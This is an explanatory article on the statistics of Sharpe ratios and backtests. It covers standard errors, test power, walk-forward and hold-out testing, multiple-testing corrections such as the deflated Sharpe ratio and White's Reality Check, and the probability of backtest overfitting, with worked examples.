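A measured Sharpe ratio is an estimate of a strategy's true Sharpe ratio, which is the value it would settle at over an endless record under unchanged conditions. Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, worked out how far the estimate typically strays from the truth. In the annual form that Bailey and colleagues use, the standard error is

$$SE(\widehat{SR}) \approx \sqrt{\frac{1 + SR^2/(2q)}{y}},$$

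where $y$ is the number of years and $q$ is the number of returns per year. The formula assumes a large sample of independent returns from a single normal distribution. With daily returns and a true Sharpe ratio of 1, the numerator is 1.002, so the standard error is almost exactly $1/\sqrt{y}$. After two years it is 0.71. A measured Sharpe ratio of 1 is then compatible, at the usual 95% level, with true values from about −0.4 to 2.4.

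Measuring returns more often barely reduces the standard error. Over two years, it is 0.72 with monthly returns and 0.71 with daily returns. Daily prices give a much more precise estimate of a strategy's volatility, but its average logarithmic return depends only on its starting value, final value and the time between them.

Pav (2021), in *Notes on the Sharpe ratio*, points out that the Sharpe ratio is a rescaled t-statistic, the standard measure of whether an average differs from zero by more than chance would explain. For an annualized Sharpe ratio estimated from $y$ years of returns, $t = \widehat{SR}\sqrt{y}$, so a Sharpe ratio of 1 over four years is a t-statistic of 2. Pav thinks most practitioners don't know this, and so they miss what statisticians have long known about how often t-tests fail.

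With errors this large, even a clean hold-out year can easily favor the wrong strategy. If one strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of 1 and an unrelated one has a true Sharpe ratio of 0, the second will do better in about a quarter of one-year tests. A year of live results has the same sampling error.

### Skewed, fat-tailed and dependent returns

Many strategies make small, regular gains and occasionally take a large loss. Pav gives a correction by Mertens for returns of this kind:

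$$SE(\hat\zeta) \approx \sqrt{\frac{1 - \gamma_3\,\zeta + \frac{\gamma_4 - 1}{4}\,\zeta^2}{n}}$$

Here $\zeta$ is the Sharpe ratio per period and $n$ is the number of periods. Skewness, $\gamma_3$, is negative when the extreme returns are mostly losses. Kurtosis, $\gamma_4$, measures how fat the tails are and equals 3 for a normal distribution.

For daily returns the correction is usually small. If a strategy has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1 and the same skewness and kurtosis as the S&P 500 (about −1 and 29 in Pav's data), the standard error of its Sharpe ratio is only 4% larger than the normal formula gives. The correction matters more for monthly returns with a strong negative skew. *The Sharp Razor* (López de Prado, 2017) gives the example of a fund with two years of monthly returns, an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.59, a skewness of −2.4 and a kurtosis of 10.2. If its returns were normal, the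 p-value (the chance that a worthless fund would do at least this well) would be about 0.02. The correction raises it to 0.09, so the fund no longer passes a test at the 5% level.

The correction has to use the skewness in the sample, but the sample may not contain the rare, large loss that the correction needs to account for. Pav imagines a hedge fund that secretly sells insurance and has had no claims for five years. Its record looks excellent, and the data show no sign of the risk. If a crash that wipes out the gains comes once every ten years on average, about four in five two-year hold-outs will contain no crash.

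Serial correlation, in which each return is correlated with the one before, causes a different error. If that correlation is $\nu$, the t-statistic of a worthless strategy has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{(1+\nu)/(1-\nu)}$ instead of 1. With a correlation of 0.2, about 9% of worthless strategies pass a 5% test. Serial correlation is especially common in the returns of hedge funds that hold rarely traded assets, because the prices they report lag behind the market. Lo found that it could overstate a hedge fund's annual Sharpe ratio by as much as 65%.

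Mertens' formula can't hold in general for serially correlated returns, although *The Sharp Razor* states that it does. For a worthless strategy $\zeta$ is zero, so the formula gives an error of $1/\sqrt{n}$ whatever the serial correlation, but Pav's simulations show that the error depends on that correlation. *Sharpe Ratio Inference* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, 2026) later gave a formula for returns that are both non-normal and serially correlated. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails* (2026) covers returns with clustered volatility. It also shows that the $1/\sqrt{n}$ rule holds only if the estimated variance converges at that rate too, which very fat tails can prevent.

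If a model's forecasts barely change from day to day, its daily information coefficients (ICs) for overlapping 20-day labels are about as correlated as the labels themselves. A sample of 500 daily ICs then contains only about 25 separate 20-day periods, so treating the ICs as independent overstates the t-statistic by a factor of about $\sqrt{20}$, or 4.5.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose an analyst holds out two years of data and passes a strategy if its Sharpe ratio is significantly above zero in a one-sided 5% test. To pass, the strategy needs a Sharpe ratio above 1.16, which is 1.645 standard errors. A worthless strategy has a 5% chance of passing, and one with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 has about a 41% chance, because the threshold is above its true ratio.

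A Sharpe ratio of 1 would be an excellent result, but most two-year tests of such a strategy would reject it.

The meaning of a pass also depends on how many candidates were any good to begin with. Suppose that one in twenty is real, with a true Sharpe ratio of 1, and that the other nineteen are worthless. If 1,000 such candidates each take the test once, the results will on average be:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
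| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Worthless | 48 | 902 | 950 |
| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

Only about 30% of the strategies that pass are real. That is six times the original 5%, so passing is useful evidence, but anyone who invests in a strategy because it passed is probably investing in noise. Failing is weaker evidence, since about 3% of the strategies that fail are real, compared with 5% before the test.

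The size of a passing score also does little to distinguish real strategies from worthless ones. Real strategies that pass have an average measured Sharpe ratio of about 1.7, and worthless ones that pass average about 1.5. Both averages overstate the true ratios, because a strategy usually needs some luck to pass. A sensible forecast of a passing strategy's Sharpe ratio is about 0.3, which is the 30% chance that it is real multiplied by a real strategy's true ratio of 1.

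Passing a test at the 5% significance level does not mean that a strategy has a 95% chance of working. López de Prado and colleagues list this confusion among five common errors in the use of Sharpe ratios. *The Sharp Razor*, a set of slides, comes close to making the same error when it describes the "probabilistic Sharpe ratio", which is one minus a p-value, as the probability that the true ratio exceeds a benchmark. Interpreting it that way would require an assumption about how common good strategies are.

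A longer test helps only up to a point. Even if every real strategy passed, the 48 lucky ones would still pass too, so a strategy that passed would have a 51% chance of being real. The analyst also needs a stricter pass mark. With two years of data, tightening the test to 1% raises the chance that a passing strategy is real to 49%, but 82% of real strategies fail. With ten years of data and the same 1% test, 80% of real strategies pass, and 81% of the strategies that pass are real.

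The one-in-twenty figure is an assumption, and nobody knows the true proportion. Passing the original two-year test raises a candidate's chance of being real to 89% if half of all candidates are real, but only to about 8% if one in a hundred is. All of these figures assume that the analyst tests each candidate once and doesn't pick the best of many scores. Picking the best score requires a much higher pass mark.

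### How many years a test needs

Pav gives a simple rule for the length of test needed to detect a real strategy:

$$y \approx \frac{c}{SR^2}$$

For a one-sided 5% test, $c$ is 2.72 for a 50% chance of detecting the strategy and 6.20 for an 80% chance. Statisticians call this chance the power of the test and often aim for 80%. Halving the Sharpe ratio quadruples the time required because the ratio is squared.

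| True Sharpe ratio | Power after 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years | Years for 80% power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 13% | 17% | 30% | 47% | 25 |
| 1 | 26% | 41% | 72% | 94% | 6 |
| 2 | 64% | 88% | over 99% | over 99% | 1.6 |

American stocks have a Sharpe ratio of 0.374. By this rule, showing with 80% power that they beat a safe asset would take about 44 years, longer than most fund managers get. Pav notes that if investors run this test after one year, a manager needs a true Sharpe ratio of about 1.65 to have an even chance of passing.

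The minimum track record length approaches the problem from the other side. It takes a measured Sharpe ratio and gives the number of observations at which that ratio would become significant. Bailey and López de Prado derived it from Mertens' formula:

$$MinTRL = 1 + \left(1 - \gamma_3\,\hat\zeta + \frac{\gamma_4 - 1}{4}\,\hat\zeta^2\right)\left(\frac{z_\alpha}{\hat\zeta - \zeta^*}\right)^2$$

Here $\hat\zeta$ is the measured Sharpe ratio per period, $\zeta^*$ is the benchmark it has to beat, and $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for a 5% test. For a benchmark of zero and normal daily returns, the required track record is 2.71 years if the measured annual ratio is 1, and 10.83 years if it is 0.5. With monthly returns, a skewness of −0.72 and a kurtosis of 5.78, the required track record for a ratio of 1 is 3.62 years.

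It takes far longer to show that the true Sharpe ratio is above a benchmark when the benchmark is close to the measured ratio. López de Prado applied the formula to indices of hedge fund styles. For one index of quantitative funds, with a measured Sharpe ratio of 0.506, it would take 11 years of returns to show that the true ratio was above zero and about 77,000 years to show that it was above 0.5.

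The minimum track record length is better suited to judging an existing record than to planning a test, because a test of that length will be too short. The 2.71 years it gives for a Sharpe ratio of 1 is essentially Pav's figure for 50% power. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 will measure below 1 about half the time, and will then fail the test.

All of these calculations also need enough separate bets for luck to average out. *On the Boundary of Admission Gates* (2026), a study of rules for accepting trading strategies, checked this before comparing any portfolios. Its data covered 29 Chinese exchange-traded funds, and a minimum holding period of 30 days allowed at most 13 trades in its 322-day training window. Reaching a t-statistic of 2 would take 93 trades if the average trade gained 1.25% with a standard deviation of 6%, and 576 trades if the average gain were 0.5%. The study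 estimated that a proper comparison would need roughly 37 years of data, and it switched to artificially planted effects.

### Walk-forward testing step by step

A single hold-out tests on only a small part of the record and keeps the model fixed, although most traders would refit it as new data arrived. Walk-forward testing addresses both problems. Robert Pardo presented it in 1992 in *Design, Testing and Optimization of Trading Systems* as a way to keep re-optimising the settings of a trading rule. Researchers now use it to refit statistical models.

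With ten years of daily data and 20-day labels, it might go as follows:

1. Take the first four years as the initial training window.
2. Choose how the window will move. An expanding window keeps all past data, and a rolling window keeps a fixed length, such as the most recent four years.
3. Tune the model's settings inside the training window, for example by fitting on its first three years and comparing settings on the fourth. Then refit the chosen version on the whole window.
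4. Leave a gap before the test period, so that every training label is complete before the first forecast and the trader has time to place orders.
5. Run the fitted model on the next three months without changing it, and subtract trading costs.
6. Move forward three months and repeat steps 3 to 5 until the data run out.
7. Join the 24 quarterly test periods in date order and calculate one Sharpe ratio from the joined returns.

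The joined record covers six years, which gives 79% power for a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1, compared with 41% for a two-year hold-out. Dividing the same six years into more test periods would not increase the power. *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* reports a Sharpe ratio of 0.33 over 34 quarterly tests between 2015 and 2024. Those tests cover 8.5 years, for which the simple formula gives a standard error of 0.34 and a two-sided p-value of 0.34, matching the study's reported p-value. Detecting a true ratio of 0.33 with 80% power would take about 57 years of data.

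The study also found that its strategy lost money in 2015–2019 and made money in the more volatile years 2020–2024, and it concluded that the signals need volatile markets. That may be true, but each half has a standard error of nearly 0.5, so the difference between them could easily be luck.

### Where walk-forward tests fail

The early models in a walk-forward test are trained on little data. *In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Sharpe Ratios for Linear Predictive Models* found that the share of the in-sample Sharpe ratio that remains out of sample rises with the length of the training data and falls as the number of signals grows. By Schnaubelt's approximation, a monthly model with one predictor and a true correlation of 0.07 needs about 200 months of training data before its forecasts are expected to beat the historical average. If a walk-forward test of such a model starts after five years,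 the models tested in the first dozen years would be expected to forecast worse than the historical average, even though the signal is real.

The length of the training window also affects the result, and there is no agreed way to choose it. A long window reduces estimation error, but a short one adapts faster when the market changes. Published exchange-rate studies have used windows from 93 to 216 months long. An analyst who tries several lengths and reports the best result is fitting one more setting to the data.

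Like a hold-out test, a walk-forward test follows one path through history. *Backtesting with Historical Market Data* runs both tests on the same portfolio rules. Among three rules, the one that puts all the money in the share with the highest estimated return had the best Sharpe ratio in the hold-out test (1.62) and the worst in the walk-forward test (0.54). Refitting probably explains part of the drop, because the hold-out version kept its original choice throughout and the walk-forward version chose again every day. The dates also mattered, since an equally weighted portfolio, which has nothing to fit, returned 49% a year in one test and 33% in the other.

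A joined record also combines results from many fitted models, usually not including the one the trader deploys, so it is evidence about the procedure used to build them. The deployed model may be better than the earlier ones because it has more training data, or worse if the market has changed.

Researchers may also want to know how much a set of predictors would be worth if they could estimate the relationship between the predictors and returns perfectly. Barendse and Cheng (2026), in *Sharpe Ratio Inference after Machine Learning*, show that the usual confidence intervals for this quantity can be wrong because they ignore the error in the estimated forecasts. Having data on thousands of shares doesn't necessarily solve the problem, since shares move together and often have predictors in common. Barendse and Cheng's corrected intervals are wider in some cases and narrower in others. When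 they reanalysed a well-known set of stock predictors, the strongest gains from buying the shares with the highest forecasts and betting against those with the lowest remained significant, but no strategy for timing the whole market significantly beat any benchmark.

The PepsiCo and Coca-Cola trading rule in *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* shows several of these problems. Its Sharpe ratio over the three test years combined was 0.64, but all of the profit came from the first year, 2020, when the pandemic drove the two share prices apart and then back together. The other two years lost money. Over three years the standard error is about 0.58, so a Sharpe ratio of 0.64 gives a one-sided p-value of roughly 0.13, and even that overstates the evidence because the rule made so few trades. In a separate backtest over 2018–2023, leaving out February to April 2020 cut the Sharpe ratio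 from 0.67 to 0.28.

The walk-forward test also did not update the most important assumption, the hedge ratio, which sets how many Coca-Cola shares to trade against each PepsiCo share. It re-optimised only the thresholds for opening and closing trades and kept the ratio at 1.66, estimated from 2013–2018 data. When the study tested the final rule on data from 2023 onwards, the rule opened one trade, never reached its closing threshold and lost about $28,000 of its $100,000 starting capital. The hedge ratio estimated on the new data was −0.24. The strategy still lost about $27,000 with one method of updating the ratio during the test and $33,000 with another. One losing trade proves very little, but the change in the hedge ratio suggests that the two prices no longer moved together as they had.

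### The case against holding data back

Since statistical power is so scarce, some econometricians argue that researchers shouldn't hold data back at all. Economists had often found that a predictor was significant in-sample but not out-of-sample, and many concluded that the in-sample result was spurious. Inoue and Kilian (2005) dispute this in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, arguing that neither data mining nor unmodelled structural change under the null hypothesis plausibly explains the pattern. In a working-paper version, they offer a simpler explanation, that in-sample tests have more power.

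If a predictor has a true correlation of 0.07 with next month's return and the researcher has 40 years of data, a one-sided 5% test on all 480 months detects it about 46% of the time. A test on the last 144 months, or 30% of the data, detects it at most 21% of the time. A researcher who runs both tests will often find that the predictor is significant in-sample but not out-of-sample, even though the correlation is real and has not changed.

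Holding data back doesn't necessarily give better protection against false discoveries. In the 2002 version of their paper, Inoue and Kilian show that in-sample and out-of-sample tests are equally reliable when there is no predictability, provided that researchers use appropriate critical values (pass marks). Researchers can also data-mine out-of-sample results by trying many predictors and reporting the one with the best score.

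In 2015, Francis Diebold similarly complained that researchers were using the Diebold–Mariano test to compare models through simulated out-of-sample forecasts. Diebold had helped create the test, which is a standard way to compare the accuracy of two sets of forecasts. Diebold argued that full-sample methods are better for comparing models, and that holding data back protects much less against overfitting than people assume. But Diebold accepted that simulated forecasts are useful for learning how models performed in particular historical periods.

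This argument depends heavily on the condition about critical values. The right critical value for an in-sample test depends on everything the researcher tried, including ideas dropped after a glance at a chart, and researchers rarely record all of that. The usual critical values for a regression coefficient also don't apply to a neural network with thousands of parameters. A hold-out set that nobody has looked at avoids both problems, because the analyst can use it to test a model once without knowing how the model was developed.

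Markets change, which is another reason to test on recent data. Suppose a predictor had a correlation of 0.15 with monthly returns for 30 years and none for the next 10. Its expected t-statistic over the full 40 years is about 2.5, so an in-sample test will usually find it significant. That finding would be correct for the whole period but useless to a trader today. A test on the last 10 years would usually find no significant correlation. Inoue and Kilian's point about structural change concerns a predictor that never worked, so it doesn't rule out this case.

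In-sample and out-of-sample tests also answer somewhat different questions. A researcher who wants to know whether dividends have ever helped predict returns should probably use all the data. A trader needs to know whether a model estimated from limited data will forecast well enough to make money. Clark and McCracken (2009), in *In-Sample Tests of Predictive Ability*, try to answer the trader's question without a hold-out. Their in-sample tests check whether a predictor has any real predictive power and whether the data allow its effect to be estimated precisely enough to improve forecasts. For return models built by a long and undocumented search, though, a hold-out seems worth the loss of statistical power.

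### The Clark–West correction

Researchers can recover some of the lost statistical power by correcting the comparison with the historical average for estimation error. Because of this error, a model that adds one worthless predictor to the average has a negative expected out-of-sample R², about −0.5% with 200 months of training data. Requiring a positive R² is therefore too strict a test of whether a predictor contains any information about returns.

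Todd Clark and Kenneth West proposed a correction in 2007. Let $\bar r_t$ be the forecast from the historical average and $\hat r_t$ the forecast from the larger model. If the predictor is worthless, the larger model's expected squared error exceeds the other's by the average of $(\hat r_t - \bar r_t)^2$, so they subtract that amount before comparing the two:

$$f_t = (r_t - \bar r_t)^2 - \left[(r_t - \hat r_t)^2 - (\hat r_t - \bar r_t)^2\right]$$

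The researcher averages $f_t$ over the test period and runs a one-sided t-test on the result. Multiplying out the squares gives

$$f_t = 2\,(r_t - \bar r_t)(\hat r_t - \bar r_t).$$

This is positive whenever the model's forecast and the return are on the same side of the historical average. Half of it is the profit, relative to the average return, of a trader whose position is $\hat r_t - \bar r_t$. The Clark–West test is therefore close to a test of whether that trader's Sharpe ratio is above zero, and it needs about as many years of data.

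A model can pass the Clark–West test and still have a negative out-of-sample R². Passing is evidence that the predictor contains information, while the negative R² means the forecasts were less accurate than the historical average. Shrinking the forecasts towards that average may fix this, but a trader who uses them unchanged will take positions that are too large.

### Choosing where to split the data

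In a hold-out test, the analyst chooses where the training data end. Any reasonable date is acceptable if the analyst fixes it before seeing results, but an analyst who knows the history can choose a date that makes the model look good. In the PepsiCo and Coca-Cola study, a test record starting in January 2020 has a Sharpe ratio of 0.64, while one starting in January 2021 contains only the two losing years.

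Suppose a strategy is worthless and the analyst can choose to hold out the last two, four or eight years. The strategy has a 5% chance of passing a test at the 5% level in each hold-out period, and about a 10% chance of passing in at least one. Adding one-year and sixteen-year periods raises that chance to roughly 15%. It would be 23% if the five tests were independent, but it is lower because the periods overlap.

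Peter Hansen and Allan Timmermann found in 2012 that choosing the split after the fact can badly distort standard tests of forecast accuracy. False positives were most likely when the test period was short, and the power to detect real predictability was greatest when it was long. An analyst who searches for a good split will therefore tend to get a short test period, which is also the least informative kind. Hansen and Timmermann proposed a test that allows for a search over many split dates. The same year, Barbara Rossi and Atsushi Inoue proposed similar tests that evaluate forecasts over a range of training-window lengths, so that the result doesn't depend on one favourable choice.

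An analyst can get much of the same protection by writing down the split date and window length before fitting any model. A reader of a finished study can ask for the results with other split dates. If moving the split by a year reverses the conclusion, the test period was probably too short to support it.

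## What repeated testing does to unseen data

A single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of passing a worthless strategy. If an analyst tries ten unrelated worthless strategies on the same hold-out, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or 40%. With 45 strategies it is 90%. Using the hold-out results to choose a strategy turns the hold-out into training data, even if no model was trained on it.

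Screening strategies in-sample first doesn't solve the problem. One worthless strategy in 20 passes a 5% test in-sample, and one in 20 of those passes again on the hold-out, so about one in 400 passes both. A computer can try 400 variants in seconds. Bailey, Ger and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical Overfitting and Backtest Performance*, object to hold-outs because the method takes no account of how many variants the analyst tried.

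The damage is greater when the analyst builds on the results. If an analyst tests 20 unrelated, worthless trading rules on a two-year hold-out, about ten will make money. The analyst then combines those ten equally and tests the combination on the same two years. The ten rules have an average Sharpe ratio of 0.56 over that period, and spreading money over ten unrelated rules divides the volatility by $\sqrt{10}$, so the combination has a Sharpe ratio of about 1.8, although its true Sharpe ratio is zero. Picking the best of the 20 rules would have given about 1.3, even though that requires each rule's actual score and the combination used only whether each rule made money.

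Analysts can overfit the joined record of a walk-forward test in the same way. At each step the model has trained only on earlier data, so the test looks clean, but the analyst sees the whole record at the end. If it is disappointing, the analyst may switch from an expanding window to a rolling one, drop a predictor or refit monthly instead of quarterly, and then run the test again. Each version is another trial on the same years. Over six years, the best of 20 unrelated worthless versions would have an expected Sharpe ratio of about 0.8, twice that of American stocks. (Versions of one strategy usually resemble one another, which makes the inflation smaller.)

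### The best of many worthless strategies

In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, Bailey and colleagues calculate how good the best of $N$ worthless strategies will look. Over one year, the measured Sharpe ratio of a worthless strategy is roughly a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For $N$ independent strategies, the expected value of the highest draw is approximately

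$$M_N \approx (1-\gamma_E)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left[1-\frac{1}{N}\right] + \gamma_E\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left[1-\frac{1}{Ne}\right].$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, $e$ is about 2.718, and $\gamma_E$ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. The first $\Phi^{-1}$ term is the score that one worthless strategy in $N$ would exceed, and the second is the score that one in $eN$ would exceed. For large $N$, the highest score follows a skewed distribution called the Gumbel, whose mean lies between these two scores.

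With ten strategies, the two scores are 1.28 and 1.79, which gives an expected best Sharpe ratio of 1.57. The exact figure is 1.54, and the approximation improves as $N$ grows. Ten attempts on one year of data are therefore enough, on average, to produce a Sharpe ratio that would attract investors.

The expected maximum rises slowly with $N$ and stays below $\sqrt{2\ln N}$, but the number of trials rises very quickly with the number of settings. A strategy with seven yes-or-no settings has 128 versions. If their results were independent, the best would have an expected Sharpe ratio above 2.6 after one year.

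### The minimum backtest length

More data reduce the problem, because luck averages out. Over $y$ years the standard deviation of a worthless strategy's Sharpe ratio is $1/\sqrt{y}$ instead of 1, so the expected best of $N$ is $M_N/\sqrt{y}$. Setting this equal to a chosen Sharpe ratio $S^*$ and solving for $y$ gives what Bailey and colleagues call the minimum backtest length:

$$MinBTL \approx \left(\frac{M_N}{S^*}\right)^2 < \frac{2\ln N}{(S^*)^2}$$

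| Independent trials | Expected best Sharpe ratio, 1 year | Expected best, 5 years | Years that bring the expected best down to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 1.39 | 0.62 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 2.5 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 10.6 |

The row for 45 trials is Bailey and colleagues' best-known example. If a researcher tries 45 independent configurations of a worthless strategy on five years of data, the chance that the best Sharpe ratio reaches 1 is about 44%. Bailey and colleagues overstate the risk when they write that trying more than 45 makes such a result almost guaranteed. The chance is still far too high for anyone relying on the result, and they describe their minimum length of data as necessary but not sufficient. Cutting the chance to 5% would take about 9.3 years of data.

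If only five years of data are available, the researcher can instead require a higher Sharpe ratio. A single strategy needs a Sharpe ratio of 0.74 to pass a one-sided 5% test, while the best of 45 independent strategies needs 1.36.

### When overfitted strategies lose money

An overfitted strategy with no signal should earn about zero before costs. Bailey and colleagues first confirmed this by simulating 1,000 random walks, treating each as the cumulative profit of one strategy, and choosing the strategy with the best Sharpe ratio in the first half of the data. Over many repetitions, the chosen strategy's Sharpe ratio averaged about 1.7 in the first half and zero in the second.

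They then argue that in real markets the outcome is often worse, because profits have memory. In one version of the simulation, they shifted every series so that all strategies had the same average profit over the full period. The best strategy in the first half then had to be the worst in the second, as a matter of arithmetic. In another version, cumulative profit $m_t$ is drawn back towards a long-run level $\mu$:

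$$m_t = (1-\varphi)\mu + \varphi m_{t-1} + \sigma\varepsilon_t$$

With $\varphi = 0.995$, half of any deviation from $\mu$ disappears within 138 observations on average. If a strategy starts at the long-run level and makes a profit over 500 observations, its expected loss over the next 500 is about 92% of that profit, so the strategy with the largest profit also has the largest expected loss.

The result holds only if cumulative profit reverts, which is a much stronger condition than serial correlation in returns. Bailey and colleagues say that most hedge fund strategies have this kind of memory. But the serial correlation that Lo found in hedge fund returns is mostly positive rather than negative, so a good month tends to be followed by another. A strategy whose profits reliably reversed would also be valuable, because a trader could bet against it after a good run.

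Such reversals surely happen sometimes, for example when too many funds crowd into one trade or a bubble bursts. A search that picks whatever rose most will tend to find these trades near their peak. An overfitted strategy can therefore lose money, but this doesn't support Bailey and colleagues' broader claim that a good backtest predicts losses whenever advisers fail to control for overfitting.

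### Deflating the Sharpe ratio

The simplest correction for testing many strategies adjusts the p-value. If a worthless strategy would do at least this well with probability $p$, the best of $N$ independent ones would do so with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. Campbell Harvey and Yan Liu convert the adjusted p-value back into a smaller Sharpe ratio and call the reduction a haircut. *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (Koshiyama and Firoozye, 2019) gives an example in which ten trials raise a p-value of 0.05 to 0.40, which cuts the Sharpe ratio by 57%. With the same number of trials, a stronger result with a t-statistic of 4 loses only 15%, so a fixed discount, such as halving every backtested Sharpe ratio, cuts strong results too much and weak ones too little.

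Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, combine a correction for the number of trials with one for skewed and fat-tailed returns. The analyst first calculates the Sharpe ratio that the best of $N$ worthless trials would be expected to reach:

$$\zeta_0 = s_\zeta M_N$$

Here $s_\zeta$ is the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios of all the trials. The analyst then compares the winner's Sharpe ratio, $\hat\zeta$, with this benchmark instead of zero, using Mertens' standard error:

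$$DSR = \Phi\left(\frac{(\hat\zeta - \zeta_0)\sqrt{n-1}}{\sqrt{1-\gamma_3\hat\zeta+\frac{\gamma_4-1}{4}\hat\zeta^2}}\right)$$

All Sharpe ratios here are per period, $n$ is the number of returns, and $\gamma_3$ and $\gamma_4$ are the skewness and kurtosis of the winner's returns. The calculation requires those returns, the Sharpe ratio of every trial and an estimate of how many trials were effectively independent.

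Suppose the best of 45 independent strategies has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years of roughly normal daily returns. If all 45 were worthless, the expected Sharpe ratio of the best one would be 1.00. Against that benchmark, the deflated Sharpe ratio is 87%, below the usual 95% threshold. Against a benchmark of zero, the same formula gives over 99.9%.

The 95% mark is stricter than a true 5% test. In this example the winner would need a Sharpe ratio of 1.74 to reach it, while 1.36 would be enough for a true 5% test. The mark is higher because the formula uses the standard error of a single strategy's Sharpe ratio, and the highest of 45 Sharpe ratios varies much less from one search to another. If all 45 strategies were worthless, the winner would pass only about 0.2% of the time. This strictness gives some protection against forgotten trials, since 1.74 would be the correct 5%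 pass mark for nearly 1,000 trials, but it also makes the test reject more strategies that work.

### The Reality Check

White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, avoids having to estimate the number of independent trials. White's test uses the full record of every model to estimate how well the best would do by luck:

1. For each model and each test date, calculate how much better or worse the model did than a benchmark, such as the historical average or holding the index.
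2. Average each model's advantage over all test dates and take the largest average.
3. Build an artificial sample of the same length by drawing blocks of consecutive dates at random, with replacement. Use the same dates for every model.
4. Calculate each model's average advantage in the artificial sample, subtract its average in the real one, and record the largest difference. The subtraction makes every model exactly as good as the benchmark, apart from luck.
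5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 at least 500 times. The p-value is the share of the recorded maxima that exceed the real one.

Drawing the same dates for every model preserves the correlations between the models' results. If 1,000 models are nearly identical, their results rise and fall together in every artificial sample, and the best result is barely higher than it would be for one model. Drawing blocks of consecutive days preserves short-term dependence between days.

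White applied the Reality Check to forecasts of daily S&P 500 returns from June 1991 to May 1994. The models were all 3,654 combinations of three predictors from a list of 29 technical indicators, and the benchmark was a constant forecast. The best model had a p-value of 0.107 when tested as if it were the only one, and 0.367 under the Reality Check, which accounts for all the models tried.

The analyst has to keep the results of every model, including the failures. White notes that researchers could share one search without revealing their models if they agreed on the data, the benchmark and the random dates, and passed along only the largest values found so far.

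Including many bad models makes the test too cautious. Step 4 treats even a hopeless model as though it matched the benchmark. If that model's results are very volatile, it will often produce the largest difference in the artificial samples, so good models need a larger advantage to pass. Peter Hansen's 2005 refinement, the test for superior predictive ability, divides each model's advantage by its standard error, so that volatile models don't dominate, and stops treating clearly inferior models as equal to the benchmark. With 758 test days, as in White's example, a model counts as clearly inferior if it is more than about 1.9 standard errors worse than the benchmark.

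### The probability of backtest overfitting

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, measure something different: how often the strategy that wins on one half of the data does worse than the median strategy on the other half. Their procedure is as follows:

1. Put the returns of all $N$ strategies in a matrix, with a row for each date and a column for each strategy.
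2. Cut the rows into an even number $S$ of consecutive blocks of equal length.
3. Choose half of the blocks as training data and use the rest as test data. Do this in every possible way. With 16 blocks there are 12,870 splits.
4. In each split, find the strategy with the best performance on the training half, and rank it among all $N$ strategies on the test half.
5. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of splits in which this winner ranks below the median.

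In a small example, four strategies earn these profits in four blocks:

| Strategy | Block A | Block B | Block C | Block D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | −2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

A, B, C and D can be split into a training half and a test half in six ways. When A and B are the training half, strategy 1 has the highest total profit, but it comes last in C and D. When C and D are the training half, strategy 4 has the highest total profit, but it comes last in A and B. In the other four splits, strategy 3 comes first in both halves. The training winner therefore ranks below the median in the test half in two of the six splits, so the probability of overfitting is 33%.

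Subtracting 10 from every number in the table makes all four strategies lose money in every block but doesn't change their ranks, so the probability of overfitting is still 33%. A low probability means only that the selection method consistently finds strategies that are better than the rest. Bailey and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend also reporting the share of splits in which the winner loses money. Conversely, if all the strategies are excellent and almost equally good, the winner's rank is mostly luck and the probability will be high.

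The authors tested the method on their search for a monthly trading rule in a random walk, where the best of 8,800 combinations had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. The estimated probability of overfitting was 55%. When they added a real effect to the first five days of each month, the best Sharpe ratio rose only slightly, to 1.54, but the probability fell to 13%.

Other tests in the paper are less convincing. For 100 worthless strategies the method gave a probability close to 100%, but each series had been adjusted so that its Sharpe ratio over the whole sample was exactly zero. A strategy that did well in one half therefore had to do badly in the other. Without this adjustment, the winner's rank would be random and the probability would average about 50%. It could also be much lower in any one dataset, because a worthless strategy that was lucky throughout the sample will win most training halves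 and rank well in most test halves.

The large number of splits doesn't help with this because, as with combinatorial purged cross-validation, they all come from one history. The paper calculates a standard error of less than half a percentage point for 16 blocks by treating the 12,870 splits as independent observations. But they are rearrangements of the same 16 blocks, and two splits typically share half of their training blocks. Koshiyama and Firoozye criticise this overlap, and also object that many splits train on later blocks and test on earlier ones.

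The method also covers only the choice among finished strategies. Sun and Lyuu (2022) point out in *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting* that it doesn't apply unless the analyst has several strategies to choose from. If a computer reaches each strategy by a guided search, Bailey and colleagues say the matrix should include only the final result of each search. That result may already be tuned to the whole sample, in which case neither half is unseen.

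### Unrecorded and correlated trials

All these corrections depend on knowing how many trials were run. In Bailey and colleagues' experience, published backtests almost never report the number. Forgetting some trials does little harm. If an analyst ran 90 independent trials of worthless strategies on five years of data but remembers only 45, the expected best Sharpe ratio is calculated as 1.00 instead of 1.12. An analyst who reports only the winner makes a far larger error, because the result is then compared with the expected Sharpe ratio of a single worthless strategy, which is zero.

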